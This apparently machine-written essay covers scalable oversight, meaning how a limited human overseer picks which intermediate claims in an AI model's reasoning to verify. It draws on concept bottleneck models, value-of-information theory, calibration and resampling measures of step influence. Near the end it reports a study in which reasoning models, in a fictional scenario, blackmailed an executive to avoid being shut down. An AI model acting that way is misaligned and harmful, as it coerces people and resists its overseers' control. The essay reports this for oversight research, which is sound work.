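# Choosing which intermediate claims a limited human overseer should verify

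## The overseer's problem: many claims and few checks

An AI model's answer usually rests on other claims. A language model that solves a physics problem writes out a chain of steps. An X-ray classifier may first report what it detects and then compute a diagnosis from those findings. A person deciding whether to rely on the answer can check some of these claims, but seldom all of them. Choosing which ones to check is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Much of the theory for making this choice comes from older work on medical testing and decision analysis.

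Suppose a language model takes forty steps to calculate the load a bridge can carry, and an engineer has time to check three of them. If exactly one step is wrong and the engineer picks at random, she has a 7.5% chance of checking it. Yet a single logical error can derail a much larger solution, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

The engineer here is the *overseer*, the person who decides whether to rely on the model's answer and can check only part of the reasoning. Each of the forty steps is an *intermediate claim*, meaning that the answer depends on it and the engineer can check it separately. A *check* uses time or other resources to find out whether one such claim is true. The *budget* is the number of checks the engineer can make, or the total resources available for them. Here it is three checks. If the engineer finds a wrong sign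 in step 17, correcting it and having the model redo the calculation from there is an *intervention*. An *intervention policy* is a rule for choosing which claim to check next, given the results so far. A static policy, such as "always check steps 5, 20 and 35", is the same for every derivation. A dynamic policy adapts to the case, for instance by starting with the step where the model's confidence is lowest.

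Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) formalized this in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*. Checking claim *i* has a cost *q<sub>i</sub>*, and the total budget is *B*. The policy takes the set *S* of claims already checked and their true values, and returns a claim outside *S*. If the remaining budget covers the cost, the overseer checks that claim and the loop repeats; otherwise, the model gives its final answer. They assume that the cost of a claim does not depend on earlier checks. That probably suits findings on an X-ray better than steps in a proof, where understanding step 12 makes step 13 easier to check.

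Overseers have limited time to check claims, and in mathematics the shortage is getting worse. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, attack the release as pollution, but their premise that human attention is finite doesn't depend on that verdict. Software can shorten the list of claims a person has to check. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten AI-generated results from August 2026 that came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a person still had to audit took up 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements contained 218 custom definitions, and only experts could judge whether each one meant what it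 should. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing over one of the ten results.

Showing the overseer every step does not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people saw a verbose display of everything a computer-using AI agent had done, with summaries in between. The participants missed small errors that had large effects.

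### The forms that claims take

The bridge derivation is an example of a language model's written reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes such reasoning as a query, a trace and an answer. Someone has to split the trace into steps before anyone can check one. Simple rules split it at every sentence or blank line, but models format their output differently, so one step may be a line of arithmetic and another may be half a proof. An overseer who can check only three steps will therefore check very different amounts of reasoning from one model to the next.

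Other claims are subclaims of a decomposed argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) built "claim trees" about film reviews. The root of each tree was a claim such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", supported by subclaims, which were supported in turn by quotations from the review. Each human judge saw one step of a tree without the others, along with quotations that an expert had picked to rebut it, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence below it. If any step failed, the root claim was rejected. The 49 trees with two levels of evidence had 207 steps, about four per tree, and Ought collected more than 1,500 judgments to cover them. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

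Claims can also be *concepts*, the human-readable features that some image classifiers detect before they classify. Most of the direct evidence on choosing which claims to check comes from these classifiers.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older design that splits a classifier in two. The first part, *g*, takes the input *x* (the pixels of a knee X-ray) and predicts a list of concepts *c*, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, *f*, takes only those concepts and predicts the answer *y*, here the severity of arthritis. The full prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concepts are called a bottleneck because all the information that *f* gets about the X-ray has to pass through them.

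This makes an intervention easy to carry out. Suppose the model detects no narrowing of the joint and predicts mild arthritis. A radiologist looks at the image, sees clear narrowing and overwrites that value. The model then runs *f* again on the corrected list, and the predicted grade may rise. The same edit would not change the prediction in a model that predicts concepts alongside the answer, because there the answer does not depend on the predicted concepts. An intervention changes the input to the model's last stage, so we need not assume that the concept causes the disease, only that it helps to predict it.

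Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The X-ray model used 10 concepts to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird model used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, to pick one of 200 species. In both experiments, the dataset's labels supplied the corrections instead of a person. On the X-rays, replacing two concepts with their labelled values cut the typical error (the root mean squared error) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before its accuracy rose much. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic, because they gave every bird of a species the same labels and assumed an expert who never misreads an attribute.

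Replacing a predicted concept with its true value does not always help, because the effect depends on the model as well as on the check. *f* can learn from the true concepts or from the values that *g* predicts. The version trained on true concepts did slightly worse than the one trained on predicted values when no concepts were replaced, but better once all ten X-ray concepts had been, because the corrected values resembled its training data. In another version, which trained *f* and *g* together and gave little weight to concept accuracy, putting in the true values slightly increased the error.

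Both ways of ordering the checks were crude. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts once, by how much correcting each one helped on a separate set of images, and used that order for every patient. For the birds, they picked groups of attributes at random, and they noted that many of these queries were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified. They left open whether adaptive strategies, which ask for the concepts with the highest expected information gain on a particular example, would make interventions more effective. Chauhan and colleagues took up that question two years later.

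### What a check can lead to

The engineer may want only to accept or reject the answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a protocol for this in which a language model argues for a claim and a person with a limited number of rounds asks for details and checks them. The person accepts once the passed checks reach a threshold fixed in advance, rejects as soon as one check fails, and rejects by default when the rounds run out. Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/*J*. This holds whatever the model says, but a single check is weak when the list is long. With 40 requirements and one conflict, it finds the conflict 2.5% of the time. The evidence so far is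 mathematical proof plus simulations in which a second language model, rather than a person, played the verifier.

A single conflict refutes the claim that a schedule has none, but in other settings the final answer is often right even though an intermediate claim is false. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) compared medical image classifiers with concept labels from five datasets. Under the strongest earlier method, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrongly predicted concept, compared with 9.6% under the paper's own method. For written reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. An overseer might let a failed check pass if they want only the right diagnosis, but could not if they had to defend the diagnosis to a colleague.

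A check can also lead to a correction. In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023), people edited single steps in the reasoning of the language model GPT-3, and the model then answered again. Asked which number has 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones, it had written 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 303. A person changed 303 to 383, and the final answer came out right. Such corrections raised accuracy by an average of 4.68 points across eight arithmetic datasets. For this purpose, a check helps only if the recomputed answer improves, so a check spent on an error that doesn't affect the answer is wasted.

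An overseer can also use the results of checks to train a better checker. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps in mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, about eleven per solution. They used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores the correctness of each reasoning step. A training label is valuable mainly because it can help the model score many later solutions more accurately, so labels are most useful where the current checker is confidently wrong.

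### Probability, entropy and calibration

To choose among unchecked claims, a policy needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be true. Ought's tutorial *Checking reasoning steps* shows how a language model can supply these estimates. Its example is a four-step answer to the problem of sharing 4 × 2 dozen cookies among 16 people. The model judged each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were correct, and gave probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. Multiplied together, these give a 0.18 chance that the whole argument is right, although all four steps are in fact correct. The chance also falls as an argument gets longer. Even if each step has a probability of 0.99, there is only a 67% chance that all the steps in a forty-step argument are true.

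*Entropy* turns a probability into a measure of uncertainty. For a claim with probability *p* of being true it is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

measured in bits. It is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5, and it falls to 0 when the matter is settled either way. The four cookie steps come out at about 0.80, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.66 bits, so the rule "most uncertain first" would send the overseer to the third step, 96 ÷ 16 = 6, where there is nothing to find. Entropy is also blind to direction. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has the same entropy as one with a 90% chance, 0.47 bits, though the engineer would surely worry more about the 10% claim.

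Entropy also works for more than two possibilities. Cai and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem and computed the entropy of the final answers. With three solutions, the entropy is 1.58 bits if all the answers differ and 0 if they all agree. People then corrected the 40% of problems with the highest entropy. This method selects problems for a person to review but doesn't identify which step to check.

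All of this depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions each made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident, unlike networks from a decade before.

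Newer models still have this problem. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports the same. Simple corrections help. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) adjusted a language-model judge's scores with two fitted parameters, and about a hundred labelled examples were enough for the best results. But on problems that the judged model mostly failed, the judge still gave an average probability of 0.28 when the true success rate was 0.17. An overseer is likely to need help with problems like these.

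An overseer needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether to stop or spend ten more minutes on a fourth check, but not to rank claims from least to most likely, because a model can get the order right with badly inflated numbers. Even perfect calibration may not help the overseer choose which claims to check. If 90% of all steps are true and a model assigns 0.9 to every one, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to check one step before another.

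### How checking differs from buying information

The closest established field is *active feature acquisition*, which studies how to choose, case by case, which costly inputs to obtain before making a prediction. An example is a doctor who orders tests one at a time and decides after each result whether to order another or make a diagnosis. In *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025) describe the problem as a trade-off between the loss from wrong predictions and the cost of the features, sometimes with a hard limit on spending per case. They also show why it can help to choose each feature based on earlier results. One feature may reveal which of many others is the only one that matters for a given patient. A fixed list must include all of those others to be accurate for every patient, while an adaptive policy needs only the revealing feature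 and the one it identifies.

In that field, a feature is unknown until someone acquires it. An overseer has an advantage because the model already has a guess about every claim. Chauhan and colleagues draw this distinction for concepts. A classifier can often infer a bird's wing shape from the photograph before anyone asks a person, so a check on wing shape adds only the difference between the model's guess and the truth. Correcting a wrong guess may change the predicted species, while confirming a right one turns a probability into a certainty and may well leave the answer unchanged.

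## What a check is worth

A check can affect whether the overseer relies on the model's answer, even when it leaves that answer unchanged. Decision analysts value information by how much it improves such a decision. Ronald Howard set out the method in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, using the example of a company bidding for a construction contract that will go to the lowest bidder. To find the most it should pay to learn the lowest competing bid before submitting its own, the company works out its best bid and the resulting profit for every figure it might learn. It averages those profits, weighted by how likely each figure is, then subtracts the profit it expects from its best bid without the information.

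For an overseer, the net value of a check is the expected value of the best decision after the check, minus the expected value of the best decision now, minus the cost of the check. The first two terms together give the *value of information*. If *d* is a decision, *ω* the unknown facts, *u*(*d*, *ω*) the payoff and *k* a possible result of the check, it equals

Σ<sub>k</sub> P(*k*) max<sub>d</sub> E[*u*(*d*, *ω*) | *k*] − max<sub>d</sub> E[*u*(*d*, *ω*)].

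In the first term, the overseer can choose a different decision for each result, while in the second she chooses one decision and keeps it whatever the facts turn out to be.

The cost can be subtracted only if it is in the same units as the payoffs. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) lists this requirement among the practical difficulties of the approach. The engineer from the bridge example would have to decide how many minutes of checking are justified to avoid one wrong load calculation. A common shortcut is to pick the check with the highest ratio of value to cost, but Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, points out that this is not optimal in general. For example, a check worth 0.10 that costs 0.01 has a ratio of 10 and a net value of 0.09, while a check worth 0.40 that costs 0.10 has a ratio of only 4 but a net value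 of 0.30.

### Why a free check never hurts

Suppose a check is free and perfectly reliable, and the overseer is rational in the sense that she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the decision with the highest expected payoff. Let *d*\* be her best decision now. After any result *k* she can still choose *d*\*, so her best decision at that point is worth at least as much:

max<sub>d</sub> E[*u*(*d*, *ω*) | *k*] ≥ E[*u*(*d*\*, *ω*) | *k*].

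Multiplying both sides by P(*k*) and summing over all the results turns the left side into the expected value of deciding after the check. The right side becomes E[*u*(*d*\*, *ω*)], the value of the best decision now, because averaging her expectations over every possible result gives her original expectation. The value of information is therefore never negative.

A check has no value if it cannot change the decision, however much the overseer learns from it. If *d*\* is still a best decision after every possible result, the two sides of the inequality are equal for every *k*, so their difference is zero.

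Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by I. J. Good, though it is older. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. One is that the check does not alter the thing it tests. Lighting a match to make sure it is dry, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film, uses up the match. Reading a step in an AI agent's plan alters nothing, but running the step to see whether it works might. Another assumption is that the overseer expects to use the result sensibly. An overseer who knows that one failed check will make them reject everything, including good answers, may do better not to look. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the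 unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

The theorem also assumes that the decider has precise beliefs, and this assumption matters more for people who oversee AI models. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories for handling them. An engineer who can say only that a step's probability is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 has imprecise beliefs, and most readers of a model's argument are probably in her position.

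### A worked example

Suppose the engineer gains 1 if she accepts a right answer, loses 4 if she accepts a wrong one, and gets 0 if she rejects the answer. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected value of accepting it is *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4. This is positive when *p* is above 0.8, so she should accept the answer then and reject it when *p* is lower.

The answer is right if claim A holds and at least one of claims B and C holds. A might be the claim that the model used the correct load formula, while B and C each claim that a separate argument for the same steel strength is sound. The three claims are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.95 for C.

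At least one of B and C holds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975. The answer is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.8775, and accepting it now is worth 5 × 0.8775 − 4 = 0.3875. The engineer has time for one perfectly reliable check.

| Claim checked | If it is true | If it is false | Expected value after the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *p* = 0.975, accept for 0.875 | *p* = 0, reject for 0 | 0.7875 | 0.40 |
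| B | *p* = 0.9, accept for 0.5 | *p* = 0.855, accept for 0.275 | 0.3875 | 0 |
| C | *p* = 0.9, accept for 0.5 | *p* = 0.45, reject for 0 | 0.475 | 0.0875 |

The expected value after checking A is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7875, which is 0.40 more than accepting now. The whole gain comes from the 10% of cases in which A is false and she avoids a loss of 4. Checking C helps in only 5% of cases, and it saves less in those cases because B may still support the answer. Accepting at *p* = 0.45 would have lost her 1.75 on average, so the gain from checking C is 0.05 × 1.75 = 0.0875.

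B is the claim the engineer knows least about, but checking it is worth nothing because she will accept whether B is true or false. If B is false, C is still very likely to hold, so *p* falls only to 0.855.

Knowing for certain whether the answer is right would be worth 0.49, since she would avoid a loss of 4 in the 12.25% of cases where it is wrong. No check of a claim can be worth more than that, and checking A alone is worth 0.40. If each check carries a loss of 0.10, only A is worth checking. These values assume she can make only one check, and they change if she can make a second.

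Language models often get this kind of choice wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models decisions about simulated collaborators, with every probability rule and cost stated. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two collaborators before the work began and could later replace one of them. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of these scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which could not have lowered later costs. Almost all of the 108 were tests of the collaborator who would stay in place regardless. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the benchmark's 324 scenarios,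 so at least one current model can do this calculation.

### Value and entropy

Under the rule "most uncertain first", the engineer would check B first, because its entropy is 1 bit, compared with 0.47 for A and 0.29 for C. This order is almost the reverse of the order by value. The rule measures uncertainty about the claims, but her decision depends on the answer.

A better rule would score each check by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of whether the answer is right, which starts at 0.537 bits. Checking A removes 0.385 bits on average, checking C removes 0.041, and checking B removes 0.003. This rule ranks the claims correctly, but it still gives B a positive score even though checking B cannot change anything.

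Even this better rule can rank checks wrongly. Suppose a different answer is right with probability 0.9, with the same payoffs. Checking claim D would move that to 0.99 or 0.81, with equal chances. Checking claim E would move it to 0.7 one time in ten and to about 0.92 otherwise. Checking D removes 0.078 bits of entropy on average, and checking E removes only 0.026. But checking D is worth nothing, because it never takes the probability below 0.8. Checking E is worth 0.05 because it sometimes does.

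Tuisov proves that there is no limit to how far apart the two measures can get. Suppose a model drafts a medical note with two uncertain entries. The patient's preferred appointment time has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a mistake there means a loss of 0.01. The recorded allergy has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake there means a loss of 1. Checking the appointment time yields 1 bit of information and is worth 0.005. Checking the allergy yields 0.47 bits and is worth 0.1, twenty times as much. Reducing the loss from a wrong appointment time widens this gap without changing the number of bits.

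The value of a check equals the expected reduction in entropy if the overseer's job is to state a probability and her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) define the cost of uncertainty in a decision as the payoff a decider loses by not knowing the facts, and show that entropy is this cost for one decision problem among many. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the cost peaks at the threshold. With the engineer's payoffs, certainty about the answer would be worth 0.8 when *p* is 0.8 but only 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, where entropy is highest.

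An overseer can still rule out a check because it carries little information. If the loss from a bad decision is at most *L*, and a check carries *I* nats of information about the answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits), Tuisov shows that the check is worth at most *L*√(*I*/2). For B, with *L* = 4, the limit is about 0.14. The true value is 0, so the bound is loose, but an overseer who needs a check to be worth at least 0.2 could skip B from the bound alone.

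The distinction also applies to automated judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) considers a language model that picks the best of several answers and can ask a more reliable source for help. The expected gain from asking is the chance that the judge is wrong, multiplied by how much better the right choice would have been. A judge may be wrong less often when it prefers its pick by a wide margin, but its mistakes in those cases may be larger if wide margins tend to occur on hard problems. In the paper's data, the margin had a correlation of 0.063 with the judge being correct and −0.033 with the gain from asking. Both correlations are close to zero, so the mathematics supports the distinction better than the data do.

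### Information the decider already has

The engineer's check on A is worth 0.40 only if she knows nothing about A beyond its probability. If she has already redone that part of the calculation, checking it again adds nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, build this into the definition. Let *R*(*V*) be the expected payoff of a rational decider who sees the information *V*, and let *D* be the decisions that a person or a model already makes. The complementary value of *V* is then

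*R*(*D* ∪ *V*) − *R*(*D*).

The formula can use *D* to stand in for everything the decider has taken into account, because any information they use must show up as variation in their decisions. If the complementary value is low, either *V* has little bearing on the outcome or the decider already uses it.

To estimate the value of *V*, they fit two statistical models to past cases with known outcomes. One predicts the outcome from the decisions alone, and the other from the decisions and *V*. They then find the best decision under each model and average the difference in payoff. The result is the most a decider could gain from *V*, and real people may gain less.

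Guo and colleagues applied this to deepfake videos that 5,524 people had judged. An AI model's predictions held about 65% of the information value available in the data, and the people's judgments held about 15%. When people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgments still held only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused. Pointing out whether a face flickered would have added more to the human judgments than to the AI's predictions.

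They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one had more complementary value because it used two features that the participants could not interpret. Averaged over all the ways of presenting predictions, that model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, but the difference was not statistically significant. With no explanation, the less complementary model reduced errors slightly more. The expected advantage appeared only when the display highlighted the features that carried complementary information, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. Participants were given information and did not choose what to check, so the experiment supports using the measure to compare sources of information more than using it to decide what to check.

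### When the inputs are wrong

All of these calculations need estimates of the stakes, the probabilities and how the claims depend on one another. An overseer may not have reliable estimates of any of these.

The value of a check depends on the stakes. If the engineer's loss from accepting a wrong answer were 7 instead of 4, her threshold would rise to 0.875. Finding B false would then lower *p* below the threshold, and checking B would be worth 0.08. But at any threshold, checking A is worth at least as much as checking C, and checking C at least as much as checking B, so she could choose A without knowing her stakes.

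Statisticians call this a Blackwell ordering, in which one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Guo and colleagues use it for cases where the payoffs are in dispute. Doctors, for example, may penalize a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. Comparing the sources at every threshold between 0 and 1 is enough to establish the ordering. Many pairs, including claims D and E, have no such ordering. Checking E is worth more at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.95 checking D is worth 0.4 and checking E is worth nothing. To choose between them, the overseer has to know how much harm a mistake would do.

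Wrong probabilities can do more damage, because they affect both the choice of check and the decision to check at all. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains that any later decision should treat an overconfident probability only as the frequency with which it proves right. Suppose that claims like A, to which the model assigns 0.9, are true 80% of the time. The answer is then right with probability 0.78, and the engineer should reject it unless she can check something. Checking A is now worth 0.70 and checking C is worth nothing. If a check on A costs 0.5, an engineer who trusts the model's figure will think the check is not worthwhile, accept the answer, and lose 0.1 on average. She would have gained 0.2 on average, after the cost of the check, if she had checked A.

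Good calibration gives some protection against such losses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reviews theoretical work on expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When payoffs are bounded, this error sets a loose upper limit on what a decider loses by trusting the stated probabilities.

Overseers need probabilities for individual steps, and the evidence on those is discouraging. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) points out that a language model can assign a high probability to a wrong step that follows a common misconception, and a low one to a valid step with unusual wording. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on these probabilities became less well calibrated at later steps. That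 study had no labels for the steps, so it compared confidence with the correctness of the final answer and provides little direct evidence about whether a given step is true.

Accurate probabilities do not guarantee good choices. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones.

Dependence between claims is easier to overlook, because the individual probabilities can all be correct. Suppose A, B and C still have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, but the two arguments for the steel's strength share a source, so that B is always false when C is false. The engineer then can't rely on B when C fails. The answer is right with probability 0.855, and checking C is worth 0.20 instead of 0.0875. If B were instead always true when C is false, checking C would be worth nothing. She can't tell which of these situations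 she is in from the separate probabilities alone.

The way claims combine can also completely hide the value of a check. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that several pieces of information together can be worth less or more than the sum of their separate values. Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case using random bits, and the same thing could happen in a derivation with two doubtful signs. Each sign is equally likely to be right or wrong, and two wrong signs cancel, so the answer is right if both are right or both are wrong. Checking either one leaves the probability of a right answer at 0.5, and the engineer rejects the answer whatever she finds. Each check is therefore worth nothing by itself, but with her original payoffs, the two together are worth 0.5.

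## Uncertain, influential, mistaken or correctable: four properties of a reasoning step

An overseer may have any of four reasons for wanting to check a step in a model's reasoning. A step is *uncertain* if, for all she knows, it may be false. It is *influential* if the answer depends on it. It is *mistaken* if it is the first error in the reasoning, and *correctable* if replacing it would lead the model to the right answer. It is easy to treat these as one property, but a step can have any of them without the other three. The bridge calculation could contain all of these lines:

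| Property | A line that has only this property |
|---|---|
| Uncertain | "The bridge opened in 1931." The model gives this a probability of 0.5. It happens to be true, and the calculation never uses the date. |
| Influential | "Treat the deck as a beam resting on two supports." The engineer knows that this is right, and the whole calculation rests on it. |
| Mistaken | "The span is 40 metres, or 121 feet." The model is 99% sure of this, but 40 metres is 131 feet. The calculation uses metres, so the answer is right anyway. |
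| Correctable | "The loads so far are the deck and the traffic." This is true, and the model would add up the same two loads without it. The first false line is the total that follows, because the model has left out the wind. If the engineer adds the wind to this line, the answer comes out right. |

An overseer who only wants to accept or reject an answer should look for steps that are both uncertain and influential. Claim B in the engineer's worked example was the most uncertain of the three, but checking it had no value. An overseer who wants to repair the answer needs a correctable step, and usually starts by looking for the first mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits that work into three tasks: deciding whether a solution contains an error, finding the first wrong step, and producing a corrected solution.

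Influence has two meanings. An answer depends on a step *logically* if the argument for the answer fails without it, and *causally* if the model would have answered differently without it. A concept bottleneck model has to work from its concepts, but a language model still has the question in its input and may reach the same answer in another way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long true-or-false expression. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but if the model gets the right answer when it continues from every point in its reasoning, writing that step doesn't change its chance of success.

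### Measuring influence by resampling

The simplest way to measure causal influence is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried this and describe a flaw in it. If the model always writes some necessary sentence late in its reasoning, forced answers will be poor until then, and the earlier sentences that led to it get no credit. Their alternative lets the model finish. For each sentence *S<sub>i</sub>*, they:

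1. cut the text just before *S<sub>i</sub>* and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times, each time starting with a new sentence *T<sub>i</sub>*;
2. kept *S<sub>i</sub>* in place and had the model continue from there 100 times;
3. dropped the runs from step 1 in which *T<sub>i</sub>* meant much the same as *S<sub>i</sub>*, judging this by a numerical measure of similarity with the median over all sentence pairs as the cutoff;
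4. compared the final answers in the two sets of runs.

If *A*′ is the final answer without the sentence and *A* the final answer with it, the *counterfactual importance* of *S<sub>i</sub>* is

D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(*A*′ | *T<sub>i</sub>* ≉ *S<sub>i</sub>*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different.

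Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one solution takes about 14,000 runs. The runs don't use the overseer's time, but they take too much computing time for routine use.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It jumps in sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead. Forced answering misses this sentence because the model has not yet done the calculation it announces there.

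On average, sentences that make plans and sentences that express doubt or backtrack had the highest counterfactual importance. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower. Calculations scored highest, however, under forced answering and in *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which hid spans of text from the model and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Once the model has decided to convert to decimal, it will nearly always do the arithmetic, so resampling assigns the importance to the decision, while hiding text assigns it to the arithmetic. The resampling result is awkward for an overseer because a decision to convert to decimal is neither true nor false, and the claims she can check are mostly in the calculations that follow it.

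The score also doesn't distinguish sentences that make the right answer more likely from those that make it less likely. With only two possible answers, a sentence that raises the chance of the right one from 0.3 to 0.8 scores 0.84 bits, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3 scores 0.77. Du and colleagues therefore prefer a signed measure called the *advantage* of a step, which is the chance of reaching a given answer after the step minus the chance before it.

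A low score can also mislead. If two sentences each suffice for the answer, both score near zero because removing either one has no effect, even though removing both would change the answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle such *overdetermined* cases, which seem to be common. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when single steps were changed or deleted, the model could still recover the right answer from the others. Its main experiments instead kept a small set of steps and removed the rest.

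Du and colleagues tested whether an overseer could spot the influential steps by reading instead of resampling, using language models as the readers. They measured advantage with 50 runs per step and looked for steps that clearly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in a small model's mathematics solutions did. In one solution, two steps began by suggesting that there might be an error somewhere. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

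Untrained judges did little better than chance at finding influential steps. Models trained on the measured advantages did clearly better, especially on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest were influential, compared with 8% to 16% in right solutions. An overseer does not know in advance whether a solution is right or wrong, so she cannot tell which rate applies.

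### When a removed step comes back

The model may also write a removed idea again a few sentences later, in which case a single edit understates its influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by repeating the removal. After cutting a sentence and resampling, they searched the new text for the closest match. If they found a close one, they cut there and resampled again. The number of rounds an idea survives is its *resilience*. They then computed importance using only the runs in which the idea never returned:

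D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(*A*′ | *T<sub>j</sub>* ≉ *S<sub>i</sub>* for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

The only change from the *Thought Anchors* formula is that every later sentence must differ from *S<sub>i</sub>*, not just its immediate replacement.

Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They collected cases in which four reasoning models chose to blackmail him. By the single-edit measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. Once they excluded runs in which the idea came back, sentences that formed the plan were more important than the others. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would probably take to be the model's motive, had almost no effect on the outcome and disappeared for good after one to four rounds.

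The wording of an edit matters too. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point reduced it much more, and some eliminated it altogether. This is discouraging because an overseer's corrections are usually handwritten, but mathematics seems to be an exception. There, handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next few lines in only 9% of cases, compared with 25% in the blackmail scenario.

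### Locating the first error

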